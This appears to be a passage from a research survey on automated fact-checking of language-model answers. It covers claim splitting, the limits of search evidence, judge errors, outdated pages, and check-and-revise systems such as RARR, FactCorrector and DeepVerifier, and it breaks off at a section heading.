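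Most of the benefit came from the second search. It raised the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences the model accepted from 95% to 89%. The graph reduced the share of sentences that needed this extra work from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy. However, using the graph to choose which sentences to examine in parts was less than one percentage point better than choosing them at random, by length or by the number of things they mentioned.

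### Accuracy or locating errors

Splitting an answer into claims improves accuracy mainly when the judge is weak or the text runs to several sentences, and a careful split into a few pieces works better than a fine one. On single sentences, a capable judge usually does as well or better without splitting. The benefit will probably shrink further, since many of the judges tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer and current models are much stronger. Splitting also doesn't make verdicts on long answers reliable. On Bing Chat answers averaging 352 tokens, none of the splitters that Magomere and colleagues compared got balanced accuracy above 57%.

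Locating errors is a better reason to split answers into claims. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that judging a claim in one step can give the right verdict from evidence that doesn't justify it. Splitting the claim shows which evidence supports which part, but it lowers accuracy when the checker treats the parts as complete statements. For a system that revises drafts, knowing which parts are supported is worth a small loss of accuracy. Measuring factual precision also requires a list of claims to count, and that list has to be reasonably faithful to the answer.

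Good splitters can now list an answer's claims with few serious faults, at least in some fields. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits that found faults in 11, mostly minor. Correcting these and rerunning the checker changed scores by an average of only 0.006 across the whole sample. For a system that both scores and revises answers, it seems a sensible compromise to judge whole sentences first, then split those that fail or remain undecided. This won't catch a paragraph that misleads by the way it arranges true sentences.

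## Experiments on search evidence as the limit of checking

A wrong verdict can come from poor evidence or from a poor reading of good evidence, and most of the splitting experiments couldn't separate the two. Anyone improving a checker needs to know which it was, because a second search doesn't help if the judge model already had the deciding passage, and a better judge helps little if the search never found it.

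### One judge, two collections of evidence

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had the same judge check 293 claims twice, first with evidence that was easy to find and then with evidence that was hard to find. A hundred claims came from FEVER, a collection derived from Wikipedia, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, whose claims people wrote to trip up checkers. The other 100 came from *AVeriTeC* (2023), a set of 4,568 real-world claims for which annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers. For 228 claims there was reference evidence, the material on which annotators had based their label. The other 65 were Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information".

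The judge was a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and it received at most eight passages per claim. In the first round, these came from tiny stores of annotated evidence, with 46 passages for all the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten question-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. In the second round, the search covered all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages, and, for each AVeriTeC claim, an archive of web pages averaging about 550,000 passages.

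With the tiny stores, a single search returned all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final verdict was still wrong on 78 of the 293 claims, and for 56 of those 78 the judge had all the reference evidence.

One of the FEVER claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence stating that the holiday does honour those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The software's validation rules compare each verdict with the judge's own assessment of the passages. Because that assessment included no supporting passage, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information".

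The rules also overturned correct verdicts. On 33 claims, the judge had complete evidence for a definite answer, but the system returned "not enough information". The judge declined to decide in 15 of these cases, and the rules overrode it in the other 18. The most harmful rule ordered an extra check whenever a claim contained a reporting word such as "said" or "declared". It blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It was also triggered by the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because "states" can be a verb. On the AVeriTeC claims, the judge was right 71 times out of 100 before the rules were applied and 65 times after. Answering "refuted" every time would have been right 66 times.

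In the 15 cases where the judge declined, it seems to have required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not reject the claim that a film was horror when a passage called the film science fiction. On four AVeriTeC claims, it did not count a story's origin on a satirical or fabricated news site as a reason to reject the story. Pavlíček and colleagues used an AI model to sort these cases and did not have people validate the categories, so the categories are only suggestive.

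### Ten judges with the same passages

To test whether the small model was the cause, Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. All ten sometimes ended with "not enough information" on claims that had a definite label. The 9B model had the fewest such abstentions, 17 out of 215, and the highest count was 82. The 27B and 122B models from the same family had 37 and 28. Across all ten judges, the validation rules caused 85 of the 476 abstentions, and the judges themselves caused the rest.

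The mismatch in the Labor Day example also occurred with eight of the ten judges, including the largest. In 27 cases, the verdict field gave one definite answer while every passage the judge had assessed with confidence pointed to the other. Taking the answer from the passages would have been right in 19 of these cases, and a program could do that without a better model or another search.

At least seven of the ten judges abstained on the same 26 claims, but this doesn't prove that they misread good evidence, because nobody traced the reference evidence in this part of the study. All ten were open models of moderate size. The test shows that a somewhat larger model isn't necessarily a better judge, but not how the strongest current models would do.

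### What changed with the full collections

Accuracy fell on all three sets of claims when the judge had to rely on a search of the full collections.

| Evidence searched | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

The published counts also allow a breakdown of the wrong verdicts by the evidence that the judge had.

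| Situation | Tiny stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The judge had all the reference evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Some or all of the reference evidence was missing | 2 | 68 |
| Wikipedia claim labelled "not enough information" | 16 | 51 |
| Software failure, or no reference page to trace | 4 | 3 |
| Total wrong, out of 293 | 78 | 142 |

Nearly all the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from the 65 that the annotators had found undecidable, where the number of correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14. The system got 101 of the 128 claims with reference evidence right in both rounds, although the larger search found complete evidence for fewer of them. In the first round, the tiny stores contained nothing about the subject of 39 of the undecidable claims, and the judge correctly abstained on 38. The stores did contain related sentences for the other 26, and the judge was right on only 11. A search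 of all of Wikipedia finds related pages for such claims, and the judge treated them as decisive, so 48 of its 51 errors in the second round were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Passages that the annotators missed may justify some of those verdicts, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check.

The 29-point drop on AVeriTeC combines the effects of two changes. Moving from the tiny stores to the archive made the evidence harder to find, and it replaced the annotators' own answers, which sometimes state a conclusion, with raw page text, which is harder to use. The archive lacked at least one cited page for 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, but missing pages alone don't explain the drop. On the 39 claims whose cited pages were all in the archive, correct verdicts still fell from 26 to 13. The search gave the judge a passage from every cited page for only six of those 39 claims.

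### Searching more did not recover the loss

Pavlíček and colleagues tried several ways of searching more carefully. One asked the model after each search whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, what was missing. Another started with a list of questions and searched for each. The most elaborate used an agent that chose its own searches and read passages before deciding which to pass to the judge. On the full collections, the first two changed accuracy by between −2 and +3 points. The agent gained 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but lost 5 on FEVER 2.0, and it used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search.

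None of these differences was clearly larger than random variation. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the plain single search, the judge received the same input for 292 of the 293 claims and still changed its verdict on 32. In a later run with a more stable set-up, the sufficiency check recovered only 1 to 4 of the 17 to 29 points lost. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search. A fourth procedure, which fed the answer to one question into the next, lost 14 to 23 points even with the tiny stores, partly because any badly formatted reply counted as a failure. A larger model might plan and format its replies more reliably. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected the comparison in either direction.

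Dong, Li and colleagues had more success with extra searches in *Stop or Clarify?* (2027), a paper for an upcoming conference. Their system estimates the risk of stopping now and how much another search helped in similar earlier cases, then searches again only if the expected benefit exceeds a fixed threshold. It could search once more on FEVER and a set of political claims, and twice more on scientific claims. It had higher average accuracy than the other methods they tested, although the result on the 300 scientific claims was inconclusive. They used 19,998 FEVER claims, enough to detect gains that a sample of 100 would miss. The two studies are therefore compatible if selective searching brings a real but modest improvement.

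### Snippets and full pages

A search can also find the right page and show the judge too little of it. VERISCORE and SAFE both judge claims from search snippets. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, measured such snippets at an average of 24 words, while the pages they linked to averaged 7,054. Their checker downloads the pages and works in three steps:

1. A model reads a long stretch of the answer, or all of it, and extracts the claims. It also labels each one from memory as supported, not supported, irrelevant, likely supported, likely not supported or unsure.
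2. If the label is one of the first three, and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold, the label stands and no search takes place. Otherwise the software searches the web with the claim as the query and downloads the full text of the results.
3. A keyword-matching program picks the passages closest to the claim, and the judge labels it supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence or unverifiable.

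Wan and colleagues gave an example in which downloaded pages changed the verdict. The claim was that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VERISCORE's snippets gave growth figures for scattered years, and its verdict was "not enough evidence". One of the downloaded pages had a table of yearly sales, from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and the judge refuted the claim. That verdict was right, since those figures imply average growth of about 37% a year, but the judge's reasoning was weaker. It objected that growth had varied from year to year, an objection that would apply to any average growth rate.

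In a broader test, ten annotators corrected the claims and verdicts that FaStfact produced for 400 answers. FaStfact's labels matched the annotators' on 85.3% of claims, or 92.9% if refuted, conflicting and undecided claims all count as "not supported". Wan and colleagues also compared scores on a version of F1@K. This version sets K for each answer based on the annotators' count of its claims, and it penalises too many supported claims as well as too few.

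| Scored by | Average score | Tokens used per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VERISCORE | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

The comparison favours FaStfact because the annotators started from its output. The methods also differ in how they split, search and judge, so the comparison can't show how much the full pages contributed. VERISCORE and SAFE both scored the answers higher than people did, but they should have scored them lower if short snippets mainly caused true claims to fail. FaStfact was least reliable on biographies, where its average score was 0.677 and the annotators' was 0.522.

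Much of the saving comes from skipping searches. In answers written by GPT-4o, FaStfact settled about two thirds of the claims from memory. The share ranged from 53% in biographies to 85% on one set of general questions. Search results can't limit the checking of claims settled from memory, because those verdicts depend on what the checker learned in training. The checker may share a mistake with the model that wrote the answer, or miss a recent change.

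*SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared snippets with full pages more directly, using the same three open models on claims in 25 languages. The models' macro-F1 was 0.40–0.46 with Google snippets and 0.61–0.65 with fixed-length passages from the pages behind those snippets. Cutting the pages more carefully raised it only to 0.64–0.67, so most of the gain came from opening the pages. But many of those pages were fact-checking articles that gave a verdict on the very claim being checked. Such articles rarely exist for claims in a new report on an obscure subject, so the gain there will probably be smaller. In the hardest test, scores rose only from 0.20–0.22 to 0.24–0.30.

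### Out-of-date pages

A checker that reads only snippets is especially likely to miss a recent change. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. They told Luna, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. Ranking sources by reputation would not have caught this, since the article came from the company itself.

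Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same ten search results for each fact, always including the page with the current answer. When the models opened no page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. On sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. The models chose when to open a page, so harder questions could explain part of the gap. In a second test, they removed that choice by putting the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 outdated claims about sports.

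| Model | Accepted the outdated claim after its own search | Accepted it with the page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Nearly all of the two larger models' failures came from not reading the page. The smallest model often kept the old answer even when its input contained the new one. Walters and colleagues read out its intermediate predictions layer by layer. In the failed cases, the new club ranked above the old one in some earlier layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

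### Sources that disagree, or don't exist

Most fact-checking datasets had three labels until *AVeriTeC* added a fourth, for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Models do poorly on this label and on "not enough evidence". *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs* (2024) found refuted claims the easiest to recognise and these two kinds the hardest. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system scored above 0.1 on either label in the second public AVeriTeC competition, in 2025. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports the same difficulty with claims that combine images and text.

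Better searching alone would not fix this. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judge models the annotators' own evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, 150 of them labelled conflicting, so no search was involved. The judges still used "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" too rarely. The judge instructions used by Wang and colleagues in ElementCheck put both under "not enough evidence", whereas FaStfact records them separately. The distinction matters to readers because conflicting evidence calls for an account of the disagreement, while insufficient evidence calls for a better source.

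In other cases the judge has nothing to read. Web pages disappear, which is why AVeriTeC's makers saved copies of the pages they used, but the archive that Pavlíček and colleagues searched still lacked every cited page for 33 of the 99 claims. Paywalls have the same effect. Wan and colleagues list paywalled and scarce information among the limits of their checker, but they did not measure how many verdicts it affected. A checker could at least record the pages it failed to open, so that readers can tell when it found no evidence and when it couldn't access the evidence.

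### Repeated pages and poor pages

Several search results can come from the same source. In the smartphone example, FaStfact gave its judge ten passages, eight from a single page of sales statistics and two from one academic paper. The program ranked passages by how well their words matched the claim, which favors a page that repeats "smartphone", "sales" and "growth" in every paragraph. The page is also a poor source. One passage states that manufacturers shipped 43 billion phones in 2023, while the page's own table gives sales of about 1.34 billion for that year. The verdict was correct because the judge used the table, whose sales figure for 2015 agreed with the academic paper. The same page could have directly supported a claim that repeated the 43 billion figure.

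Pages written by AI models could make this worse. A detail that a model invents may appear on many sites, and a checker would then find several pages that agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that models tend to make the same mistakes, so the invented detail could also match one in the answer being checked. Wan and colleagues did not separate AI-written pages from others, so their results can't show how often this happens.

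Search engines can lead models to reliable sources, at least on prominent subjects. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had already judged. With web search, GPT-4o and its smaller version mostly cited fact-checking sites, established news outlets and government pages, and the sites they cited tended to have high reliability ratings. Such sources are unusually plentiful for political claims in the United States.

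### Why "not supported" does not mean "false"

An unsupported claim may be false or merely undocumented, and the proportions vary with the subject. According to the human labels for FaStfact's 400 answers, 18.5% of all claims were unsupported: 8.1% were refuted, 9.0% had too little evidence and most of the rest had conflicting evidence. In biographies, 64% of the unsupported claims were refuted, compared with 18% in answers to questions written by specialists, where most of the others had too little evidence.

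Contradictions were much rarer in the VERISCORE study, which used snippets. Full pages probably explain part of the difference, because they give the judge more evidence that could contradict a claim, but the two studies also used different questions and models.

A calculation shows how this affects scores. Suppose 90% of the claims in each of two reports are true, and the checker wrongly accepts 10% of the false claims in both. One report is about a famous bridge, and the checker finds support for 95% of its true claims. The other is about a footbridge in a small town, and the checker finds support for only 60%.

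| | Famous bridge | Local footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 90% |
| Measured precision | 86.5% | 55% |
| Share of rejected claims that are actually true | 33% | 80% |

The two reports are equally accurate, but their scores are more than 30 points apart. Deleting everything marked "not supported" would remove mostly errors from the first report and mostly facts from the second. The choice of source can have a similar effect even when the subject stays the same. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia, measured precision for long biographies fell by about twenty points.

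The penalty falls on claims about recent events that few pages cover yet, local matters, and specialist subjects whose sources are in journals or behind paywalls. It also falls on original work. If a report divides two published counts to get a rate that nobody has published, the checker has to do the division itself. Pavlíček and colleagues' judge abstained on four AVeriTeC claims that needed an arithmetic or evaluative step, even though it had the complete evidence. A system that uses the score to choose between drafts would tend to pick one that repeats well-documented background over one with a new calculation.

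### What a better judge can change

The 142 errors on the full collections give a rough idea of how much a better judge could achieve. In 20 cases the judge had all the reference evidence, and in 51 it should have abstained, according to the annotators. Better reading of the same passages could therefore have fixed about half of the errors. In another 68 cases, some of the reference evidence was missing, though a good judge might sometimes still reach the right verdict from other evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues' system was right on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked a cited page.

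Stronger models should help with much of the first half. They are more likely to detect outdated pages, do the arithmetic, give verdicts that match their own reasoning, and identify pages that cover the right subject but don't settle the claim. A better judge can also open a page instead of relying on the snippet. Procedure matters too. DeepFactEval far outscored VERISCORE with the same underlying model, and reading full pages was only part of the reason.

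DeVerna and colleagues found that evidence mattered much more than the model's reasoning. Without search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six-point scale, and versions trained to reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models only had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. The 0.90 therefore measures how well a checker does when a trusted organisation has already checked the claim, which is rare for claims in an AI-written report.

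A judge can't read a document that isn't available, or discover that every page it finds has copied the same mistake. If the only record of repairs to a footbridge is a paper file in a county office, the best verdict a judge can give on a claim about those repairs is "not enough evidence" until someone scans the file.

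## Experiments on checking a draft and then revising it

Verdicts improve an answer only if a system acts on them. The most direct way is to give them back to the model that wrote the draft and ask for a rewrite:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A checker extracts the claims, finds evidence and gives verdicts.
3. Software turns the failed verdicts into feedback, ideally pairing each failed claim with the passage that contradicts it.
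4. The model rewrites the draft with this feedback in its prompt.
5. The checker judges the new version, and the loop either stops or returns to step 3.

The early systems stopped after step 4, so nothing in them checked whether the rewrite was better than the draft.

### Correcting, softening and deleting

The failed claim in the Tacoma Narrows answer was the wind speed of 120 miles per hour. The model could correct it to 40, soften it to "a strong wind", or delete it. A correction needs a source with the right figure, so it is mainly an option when the evidence contradicts the claim. If the search finds no evidence for or against the claim, the model can only soften it, delete it or leave it unchanged. A system that has sampled several drafts could also replace the claim with a supported one from another draft.

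Suppose a draft has 30 claims, the checker supports 24 of them, and K is 30. The repairs affect the scores as follows:

| What happens to the six failed claims | Supported / total | Precision | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24/30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The model corrects all six | 30/30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model softens all six until they pass | 30/30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model deletes all six | 24/24 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
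| The model corrects three and gets three wrong again | 27/30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Deleting every error scores higher on precision than fixing half of them, while the two score about equally on F1@30. Neither metric distinguishes correcting a claim from softening it, although only the correction gives the user the wind speed. Hedged claims, such as "the wind may have reached 120 miles per hour", are even harder to score. A checker that drops the "may" when it extracts the claim will mark it wrong again, and one that treats hedged statements as unverifiable will skip it.

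Conformal filtering can attach a statistical guarantee to deletion, but on obscure subjects most of the deleted claims can be true.

### RARR and Chain-of-Verification

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that edits a finished text to agree with what it finds on the web. A language model writes questions about the draft, and the software searches Google for each one and keeps the most relevant passage. The model then decides whether the passage and the draft imply different answers to the question. If they do, the model makes the smallest edit that removes the disagreement. The software rejects very large edits.

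Searching with questions was safer than searching with the draft's own sentences. For example, a search using the draft's claim that California produces the most peaches found an article repeating the claim, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

Gao and colleagues scored each revision on support and preservation. Support is the share of sentences that people judged fully attributable to the evidence. Preservation is zero if the edit changed the text's intent, and otherwise falls as more characters change. Preservation is needed because an editor could get perfect support by replacing the draft with a retrieved page. On answers to factual questions, RARR raised support from 35.4% to 43.4% and scored 83.1% on preservation. An older editor, EFEC, raised support to 48.3% using the same evidence but scored only 10.4% on preservation,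 partly because it often reduced a passage to one sentence. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, their edits still scored 88% on preservation, so thorough correction doesn't require much rewriting.

RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Gao and colleagues list this as a weakness because some of those claims are made up and should be removed.

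*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which a model, without using search, writes a draft, plans questions that would test its facts, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born. Llama 65B, an older model, got only about 17% of the entries in such lists right, but answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

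The model must not see its draft while it answers the questions, or it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The table shows the effect on biographies, scored with FACTSCORE.

| Method | Factual precision | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers written together, with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
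| The same, plus an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of the facts the last method removed. Unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. That is a good tradeoff, but the tradeoff was worse for lists, where the best version cut wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per list and also lost about a third of the correct ones.

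A model that has learned something false will probably give the same wrong answer when asked about it separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection, especially for specialised fields such as engineering.

### FactCorrector

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) connects a full claim checker, *FactReasoner*, to the rewriting step. FactReasoner estimates the probability that each claim is true. FactCorrector then labels the claim true if the probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5, as happens when no passage is relevant to the claim.

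FactCorrector's feedback lists each false claim with all the passages linked to it, including any that support it, and marks unverified claims for removal. A model uses this feedback to rewrite the answer, trying to correct the false claims, and the checker scores the result. If precision has risen, the new version replaces the old one, and the loop continues until precision reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the system keeps the old version and stops.

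To test such systems, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built VELI5, a dataset of 17,522 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About half of the answers are the forum's top-voted ones, and the rest were written by a language model prompted to include factual errors. Each answer has a corrected version, which the paper calls ground truth. FactCorrector wrote these corrections, so they aren't an independent answer key, though they can serve as training data.

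The main experiment used 200 VELI5 answers and measured factual precision before and after revision. The table compares FactCorrector with RAC and with asking the model to correct the answer from memory. RAC is an earlier method that corrects each claim using only the documents found for that claim.

| Model used for checking, rewriting and scoring | Before | From memory | RAC | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
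| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector's average gain was 0.21, compared with 0.17 for rewriting from memory and 0.16 for RAC, so on these questions rewriting without a checker achieved most of the gain. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar Reddit threads in training. The checker mattered more on biographies, where rewriting from memory lowered precision with two of the four models and FactCorrector raised it with all four.

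Before revision, the same 200 answers score between 0.62 and 0.78, because the model in each row also does the scoring. This makes the gains hard to take at face value. FactCorrector accepts a rewrite only when its own checker rates it higher, and the same checker produces the final score, so any error it makes in favour of a rewrite counts as an improvement. A test with a different checker, or with human labels on the rewritten answers, would be more convincing.

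### Damage to claims that were right

A small human study examined the VELI5 corrections for 30 answers. On average, each answer contained 2.3 claims that FactCorrector had marked false or unverified and 4.4 that it had marked true. The annotators judged that the rewrites had corrected 67.4% of the first group and had left alone, undercorrected or wrongly corrected another 26.4%. Only 60.9% of the claims marked true survived intact, and 27.7% were lost entirely. An average rewrite therefore fixed about 1.5 claims marked false or unverified and lost about 1.2 marked true.

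Although the rewrites dropped claims from the original answers, they didn't have less content by the automatic measures. Coverage rose slightly on VELI5, and some rewrites contained many more claims than the originals. The model seems to write a somewhat different answer instead of repairing the old one. RARR's preservation score was designed to detect this, but FactCorrector's evaluation has no equivalent score.

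A second test gave FactCorrector 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. Another model judged that the output kept the original meaning in 87% of cases when FactCorrector ran on Mixtral, 78% on Granite, 66% on gpt-oss and 60% on Llama. Real searches seldom return such evenly balanced evidence, but a checker that finds one current page and one outdated page faces much the same problem.

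RARR made similar mistakes. A draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV.

Even a correct revision can leave the text inconsistent. One passage argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. On yes/no questions that depend on such chains of reasoning, the revised passages led to slightly fewer correct answers than the originals. Similarly, if the draft of the bridge answer went on to say that no bridge could have survived such a hurricane, that sentence would no longer make sense once the wind speed was corrected to 40 miles per hour. A checker that judges claims one at a time might still accept both the corrected speed and that sentence.

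Revision also helps little when a draft is already good. On a set of history answers with a precision of around 0.9, FactCorrector's gains were close to zero, and most of the other methods made the answers worse with most models. FactCorrector avoided this largely because it can return the original answer, as can the system of Xu and colleagues.

### Research agents that check and retry

In 2026 several groups applied the check-and-revise loop to research agents, which search the web over many steps before they answer. The gains are easier to trust than those for long texts because the questions had short answers that a grader could compare with an answer key.

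Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, built a checker called DeepVerifier. They collected 555 errors from an agent's failed attempts and sorted them into 13 kinds, such as relying on the wrong source or concluding too early. DeepVerifier summarises what the agent did, looks for behaviour that matches one of these kinds, and writes at most three follow-up questions about the weak points. A second agent searches for the answers. A judge then rates the original answer from 1 to 4, and if the rating is 1 or 2, the original agent tries again with advice.

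Checking a few weak points in an answer worked better than checking everything. On 90 answers to web-based questions, DeepVerifier, which uses questions about those weak points, caught 71% of the wrong answers. An agent that wasn't given these questions caught 48%. It tended to solve the whole task again and often repeated the original mistake. A judge that did no searching caught 14%.

The abstract gives gains of 8% to 11% on difficult subsets of two benchmarks, GAIA and XBench, but the detailed results are more mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on the full GAIA set rose from about 52% to a peak of 60% and was 59% after ten rounds. On GAIA's web questions, the final gain was 11 points. On the Chinese search benchmark XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy rose from 41% to a peak of 47% and finished at 44%. With GPT-4.1, the best gain on GAIA was 3 points.

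Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters that checks its own candidate answers. If it gets stuck, it discards everything it has gathered and starts again from the question. While its budget of 600 tool calls lasts, it can keep proposing candidates, and it compares all of them at the end. This makes it partly a method of choosing between answers. Their results separate the effect of restarting from the effect of checking:

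| Method | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp (200 questions) | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 61.2 | 75.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| With restarts | 61.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| With restarts and checking | 69.9 | 82.0 | 32.3 | 47.1 |

Checking added 8 to 10 points on every benchmark, while restarting helped only on the two BrowseComp sets, where the answers are very hard to find.

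These results don't carry over directly to reports. Zhu and colleagues note that answers to such questions are hard to find but fairly easy to check, an asymmetry that Wei found missing in essays. A short answer also contains no other facts that a revision could damage. If an agent replaces a wrong name with the right one, the whole answer is right, but a rewrite that corrects a wind speed in a report can also lose two other facts. Wan, Fang and colleagues expect their approach to extend to reports but did not test this.

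### When another round stops helping

DeepVerifier's accuracy on GAIA peaked at the fourth round. Each round corrects some wrong answers but also makes some right answers wrong, because the checker mistakenly rejects them. Wan, Fang and colleagues found that corrections are more common at first but fade quickly, while the new errors are less common but persist. Their figures for the 90 web answers imply that the checker rejected 30 of 42 wrong answers and 10 of 48 right ones. After a few rounds, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the checker can't detect or the agent can't fix.

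The best round also varies by chance. Over the first four rounds on XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy went from 42% to 47%, then 41%, then 45%. A developer can't know in advance which round will be best, so the gain after the last round is a fairer estimate than the peak gain.

A calculation suggests that long answers would reach this point sooner. The hypothetical checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Given a draft with 27 true claims and 3 false ones, it would reject on average 2.7 true claims and 2.4 false ones in the first round. If the system deletes them all, 24.3 true claims and 0.6 false ones remain. A second round with independent verdicts would reject another 2.4 true claims and 0.5 false ones, or about five true claims for every false one. If the checker repeated its first verdicts, the second round would change nothing.

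Real checkers fall between the two. For example, Pavlíček and colleagues' judge changed about 11% of its verdicts in a repeat run. Correction does less harm than deletion here, because a model that receives no contradicting passage can leave a true claim unchanged. For long answers, it seems sensible to make one round of corrections, accept a rewrite only if it scores better, and limit any second round to claims that the evidence contradicts.

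### Holding back uncertain claims without a search

A model can also learn to avoid writing doubtful claims in the first place. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a method for this called calibration-aware generation, which uses search only in training. The training software checks each step of the model's reasoning with VERISCORE and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's original answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. From these examples, the model learns to label its own reasoning steps as it goes, then write an answer that relies on the steps it labeled reliable.

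Across five sets of questions, the average F1@K of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8, and that of Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 73.1. Reinforcement learning with VERISCORE as the reward brought the same models to 68.0 and 69.2. Training them to refuse whole questions when unsure gave only 24.2 and 44.2, since a refusal also loses the claims the model did know. VERISCORE supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so these results share some of FactCorrector's weakness.

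The answers also became 56% to 63% shorter for three sizes of Qwen3, and the time to produce reasoning and answer together fell by 21% to 37%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the answers remain as informative as before, but they measure informativeness by recall at K, which stops growing at K supported claims. A long answer can therefore lose many true details without losing any recall. The result would probably suit someone who wants a short, dependable answer, but might not suit someone who asked for a detailed report.

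Where good sources exist, giving them to a model before it writes can improve its answers more than training it to be cautious, because caution doesn't supply missing facts. On biographies, Qwen3-14B scored 43.5 on its own and 54.7 after calibration training. With retrieved documents, it scored 87.6 without the training and 89.9 with it. The documents helped less on a second set of questions, raising the untrained model's score from 70.7 to 81.8.

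That makes the quality of the first search important, and *FaVe* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) moves the checking to that stage. Some systems break a complex question into a chain of smaller ones and search for each in turn. Kim and colleagues found that chaining often made answers less complete and harder to verify, and that unchecked sub-questions often did not address the user's question. Their system writes the sub-questions independently of one another and checks them with a trained selector before writing the answer. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it outperformed baselines that used ChatGPT.

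## Experiments on choosing among several drafts

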